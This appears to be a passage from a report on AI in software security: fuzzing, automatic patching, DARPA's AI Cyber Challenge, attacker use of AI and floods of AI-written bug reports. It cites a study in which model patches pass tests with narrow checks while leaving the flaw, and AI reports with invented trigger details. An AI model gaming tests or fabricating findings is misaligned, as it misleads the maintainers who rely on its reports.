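Automatic patching has therefore gone from an experiment to a working service. Kilian and Ingram did not say how many crashes CodeMender can repair or how many of its patches maintainers accept, so its success rate can't be compared with the 15% from 2024.

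Research from the password-manager company 1Password supports keeping the human review. For *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious vulnerabilities in 2026. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Some added a fragile check that passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place, like the patch that rejects only the number 200.

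The researchers chose complex vulnerabilities and varied the accuracy of the information they gave the models. Many of the memory errors in OSS-Fuzz are probably easier to repair. But the study shows that a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong, and this could also happen with Google's automatic checks, since they are tests too.

### Do models that read code make fuzzing obsolete?

A language model can also look for vulnerabilities by reading the source code, without a fuzz target. Kilian and Ingram argued that fuzzing remains necessary because agents that scan code produce many false reports and most large projects can't afford continuous scanning with the best models.

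Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown vulnerabilities, has compared the two methods directly. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) examined what two Google systems found from April to September 2026 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs and runs continuously. Big Sleep is an agent that reads each day's changes to the code and writes a test case for any bug it finds. Both send their results through ClusterFuzz.

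The result depends heavily on how the reports are counted. Big Sleep filed 441 reports and Fuzzilli 316, but some of Big Sleep's early ones concerned configuration problems with little effect on security. Among reports labelled as vulnerabilities, Fuzzilli led by 178 to 95, but many of these were duplicates because ClusterFuzz had treated slightly different crashes as separate bugs. Groß therefore counted only vulnerabilities that had led to at least one change in the code, leaving out duplicates and intended behaviour. On this measure, Big Sleep found 45 and Fuzzilli 37.

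Only 25% of the specific bugs overlapped. This probably understates how many bugs both systems could find, since developers may fix a bug that one system reports before the other reaches it. Groß and colleagues therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and estimated the overlap at about 60%. By either figure, each system found vulnerabilities the other would have missed, and Groß recommended using both.

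V8 is a demanding test for Big Sleep because Google has fuzzed it for years, including with Fuzzilli, which was built specially for JavaScript engines. Most open-source projects have had nothing comparable, so reading the code may have a larger advantage there. Groß could not compare the cost of finding each vulnerability, because neither system had been tuned for cost and only ClusterFuzz had been worked on much for efficiency. The comparison therefore doesn't test Kilian and Ingram's argument about expense. Their argument about false reports is weaker against an agent like Big Sleep, which has to supply a test case that ClusterFuzz can run.

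Models also have an advantage with logic errors that sanitizers miss, such as those on Rogers's list for cJSON. In *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find such errors, and the simplest methods worked best.

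## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and the balance between attackers and defenders

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) to see whether a program could find and repair software vulnerabilities without human help. Teams built these programs, which are called cyber reasoning systems.

DARPA had held a similar contest from 2014 to 2016, but with programs written for the event. AIxCC used real open-source software in C and Java from projects in OSS-Fuzz, according to *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The organizers planted flaws in a copy of each project, so they could score entries against a known number of flaws. The semifinal in August 2024 included the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx and the database SQLite, according to a post on the oss-sec mailing list (2024). Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*,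 counts 42 entries and $30.5 million in prize money. Seven teams won $2 million each and a place in the final.

Google offered each semifinal team $5,000 in cloud credits, as well as advice from its security experts, who also helped develop the baseline for judging entries, according to Google's *Supporting competitors for DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*. For the final, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave every team $50,000 in credits for their language models.

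### Google's trial system

Chang's team was involved before the semifinal. In a June 2024 post on its security blog, Google said that its OSS-Fuzz and Security Engineering teams had helped the organizers design the challenges and the competition framework. The teams had also tried out the contest by building a cyber reasoning system for DARPA's sample challenge, mostly without AI. The post is credited to Chang and Jonathan Metzman of OSS-Fuzz and Alex Rebert of Security Engineering.

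The sample flaw was in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which is harder to fuzz than an ordinary program. Syzkaller, an existing kernel fuzzer, was unsuitable because it tests the whole kernel, while the challenge came with a fuzz target for particular parts. The team instead adapted AFL, a fuzzer for ordinary programs, and ran the kernel in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. After each input, their code passed the kernel's coverage data to AFL and searched the kernel's log for errors detected by a sanitizer. The supplied fuzz target also kept opening files without closing them, which would soon have made further fuzzing useless, so the team's code had to close them.

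Even then, AFL could not easily find the flaw after hours of fuzzing unless the team gave it starting inputs close to the answer. Chang, Metzman and Rebert blamed the complicated input format and how slowly each run went. Coverage feedback lets a fuzzer work out a format step by step, as with the letters HI in the first section, but each step can take hundreds of attempts. They suggested that a language model could read the fuzz target's source code and write starting inputs in roughly the right format. They also thought models could improve the accuracy of static analysis, which looks for flaws without running the program and traditionally produces many false alarms.

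Their repair method, which did not involve understanding the code, started from the commit, or recorded change, that had introduced the flaw. Undoing the whole commit would stop the crash but could also remove useful changes, so they proposed leaving out different parts of it until the crash stopped and all the project's tests still passed.

They called this a "brute force approach" and expected it to fail on more complicated repairs. If a commit to the `read_message` function had added a feature and accidentally deleted the length check, restoring the deleted lines would fix the flaw. But if the function had never had a check, no combination of old and new lines would contain one. They suggested that a language model could write the missing code, preferably as an agent that compiled each patch, read the errors and tried again.

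### The 2025 final

In the final, the seven systems searched 54 million lines of code containing 63 planted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that they found 54 and patched 43. These are combined totals, so they do not show how many flaws any one system could find. The systems patched 80% of the flaws they found and 68% of all 63, although DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws identified.

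In the semifinal, the teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The systems had clearly improved by the final, though the challenges were different, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize.

The teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task. DARPA compared that cost with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is loose because a bounty pays for a flaw that the company has accepted, while the $152 does not appear to include the cost of building the systems or having people check the results.

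The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java projects and six in C, and wrote 11 patches for real flaws. According to Woeste, engineers at Ada Logics, a security firm, later reproduced 27 real issues, more than DARPA's initial count, but some did not matter for security. For example, the developers of Apache POI, a library for reading Office documents, warn users to expect any type of exception, the error signal that a Java program can raise and handle, so they do not treat one as a vulnerability. Some projects had fixed their bugs by the time the engineers checked. OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the unfixed bugs.

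### From the contest to open-source projects

All seven teams released their code, but more than six months later Chin and colleagues found the systems largely unusable by anyone else. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines in a cloud environment that the organizers had since shut down.

Chin and colleagues built OSS-CRS so that such systems could run on a single machine with a limit on model spending. It accepts projects in the OSS-Fuzz format, so it can work on more than 1,000 projects without special preparation. Adapting three of Atlantis's bug-finding programs took between one and just over four days of work each. The researchers then ran Atlantis on eight OSS-Fuzz projects, for up to 24 hours per project and with a model budget of $50 per run. They found ten previously unknown bugs, including three of high severity. When they wrote the paper, maintainers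 had fixed three of the ten, confirmed another, and not yet responded to the other six reports.

OSS-CRS still needs at least one fuzz target for each project, so the shortage that Chang's team set out to solve limits these systems too.

Woeste gives later totals for two finalists. Team Atlanta used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, and maintainers had fixed nine of them and confirmed eight more. The other finalist's system, FuzzingBrain, found 62 in 26 projects, and maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36. OpenSSF, the industry group behind Fuzz Introspector, now hosts both OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain. These finds are better evidence of practical value than the planted flaws because the systems were working on current software that nobody had altered for a test.

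### Who gains more from better tools?

Criminals can download these systems as easily as maintainers can. But when Chang, Liu and Metzman (2024) announced the 26 vulnerabilities for Google, they presented AI-assisted fuzzing as a way to "strengthen the arsenal of defenders everywhere". The detailed arguments below for and against that view are inferences from how OSS-Fuzz works and don't come from the team's posts.

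Maintainers can test new code before they release it. Many errors that OSS-Fuzz finds are regressions, and an attacker gains nothing from an error that never reaches users. When an error is in released software, a private report gives maintainers a head start on the fix. One fix to a shared library can then protect every program that uses the updated version.

Maintainers can also skip some of the work that attackers must do. An attacker who finds a crash still has to turn it into an attack, and many crashes never lead to one. OpenSSL's developers, for example, could add the missing check for CVE-2024-9143 without determining whether an attack was possible.

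On the other hand, defenders have to find and fix every dangerous flaw, while an attacker may need only one. Fuzzilli and Big Sleep each found flaws in V8 that the other would have missed, so even if defenders search first, an attacker with a different tool could find flaws that the maintainers' own testing missed. Attackers also do not have to write a patch that keeps the rest of the program working.

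The defenders' advantage is weakest just after they publish a fix, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong. OpenSSL released its fix 30 days after the OSS-Fuzz-Gen team reported the flaw, but each user was protected only after installing it. Finding and fixing flaws faster can therefore give attackers more flaws to exploit if users do not also install updates faster.

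Francis deSouza, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, predicted in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) that developers would eventually build AI into their work and make code harder to exploit than ever. He warned of a "critical window of risk" before that happens. He was writing about general-purpose models and is not part of Chang's team.

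### What attackers did in 2026

The best figures on this period come from *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, a September 2026 report by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. Mascellino (2026) summarized the main findings in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*. Public vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited about 18 vulnerabilities a month in the first eight months of 2026, up from 10.5 a month in 2025.

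Disclosures had been growing for years, so AI does not explain all of the increase. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, noted that submissions to the main US vulnerability database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. A handful of vendors also accounted for many of the 2026 disclosures. Attackers are known to have exploited only a tiny fraction of the total. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in eight months, already more than the 127 in all of 2025. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had counted over 67,000 new CVEs in 2026 by September.

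Most of the growth came from flaws that already had a fix. Zero-days, which attackers exploit before the vendor knows about them, rose from eight a month to 11. The remainder, attacks on flaws that vendors had already disclosed and patched, rose from about 2.5 a month to seven. Google's analysts thought attackers might be using AI to study patches and turn them into attacks. However, attackers also exploited 22 zero-days in August alone.

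Users may have only days to install a fix after a flaw is disclosed. An AI agent from the security company Hacktron AI, working without human direction, found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of public disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week. Finding the flaw helped defenders, but customers who were slow to update were then in greater danger.

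Google also found that 50% of the vulnerabilities it identified as likely AI discoveries, and 26% of the others, allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's computer over a network. Google rated 58% of the likely AI discoveries medium-risk and 39% low-risk, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. That leaves about 3% of each group rated above medium.

Google thought the pattern largely reflected researchers' choice to aim agents at critical infrastructure, so it does not mean that AI is naturally better at finding dangerous flaws. Google also said that public data undercounts AI discoveries, so AI probably found some of the vulnerabilities in the comparison group too. It called the confirmed exploitation of flaws found by AI an early indicator, not an established trend.

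Evidence that criminals use AI themselves is more direct. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* (May 2026), Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit could bypass two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source administration tool. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Google had high confidence that AI had helped to find the flaw as well as exploit it. The code included a severity score that the model had made up. The criminals planned a mass attack, but mistakes in their code probably interfered with it. Google warned the vendor, which issued a fix. A bypass like this is probably a logic error, so the memory-error checks that OSS-Fuzz relies on would be unlikely to catch it.

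In November, Google described exploit_agent, an automated attack system it had found on an exposed server (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). The system was designed to examine software updates, work out which flaws they fixed and attack computers that had not installed them. The server also held stolen data, but Google did not say how many attacks had succeeded. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, said attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but much faster and on a larger scale.

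Defenders have become faster too. AI agents at Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found more than 100 verified, high-severity flaws in two days, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*. Mandiant was investigating the theft of companies' source code at the time, so the thieves could have been searching the same code for flaws.

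The figures show that a published fix protects only the people who install it, and that attackers are taking advantage of the delay before others do. They are not a direct test of OSS-Fuzz, because many of the attacks were on commercial products or network equipment, which the service does not cover, and because the figures do not measure how many attacks its earlier fixes prevented.

### Too many reports

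Maintainers face more reports as well as more attacks. The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, closed its bug bounty after unconfirmed reports written by AI overwhelmed its reviewers, according to Chin and colleagues. SecurityWeek reported that the Internet Bug Bounty had paused new submissions because of an influx of AI-assisted research.

Google's bounty for its own open-source software had the same problem. In March 2026, Google complained that many AI-generated reports contained invented details of how to trigger a flaw or described bugs with little effect on security. It asked for better proof with some reports, such as a crash reproduced in OSS-Fuzz or a patch that the project had already accepted. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) nevertheless described this as a ban on AI-generated submissions.

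The stricter rules did not solve the problem, and on 1 October Google froze the part of the bounty that covers product vulnerabilities. The bounty, launched in 2022, had offered between $100 and $31,337 per report. The freeze did not affect OSS-Fuzz or earlier submissions. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Google would still accept reports about the software supply chain, such as weaknesses in how a project builds and distributes its code. Google promised an update in early 2027. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) noted that the company had spent much of the year praising AI for making bug hunting easier.

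The request for an OSS-Fuzz reproduction suggests one way to reduce the overload. People can invent convincing descriptions of flaws, but a maintainer can check a crashing input by running it. Requiring a reproduction would remove many invalid reports, although a faulty fuzz target can also produce a reproducible crash.

Valid reports also create work for maintainers. Chin and colleagues describe how maintainers of FFmpeg, a set of tools for video and audio, criticized Google for reporting real bugs without supplying patches, and called the reports "CVE slop". Google's engineers had recognized the problem in early 2024, when the company wrote that "for security to improve, those bugs also need to be patched" and that finding the engineering hours had long been a struggle. Kilian and Ingram gave the same reason for attaching automatic patches to OSS-Fuzz reports in July 2026.

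After AIxCC, OpenSSF arranged for people to check the real bugs before anyone reported them to a project. Several reports included a patch written by one of the systems. OpenSSF and its partner, the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, plan to keep helping check both reports and patches.
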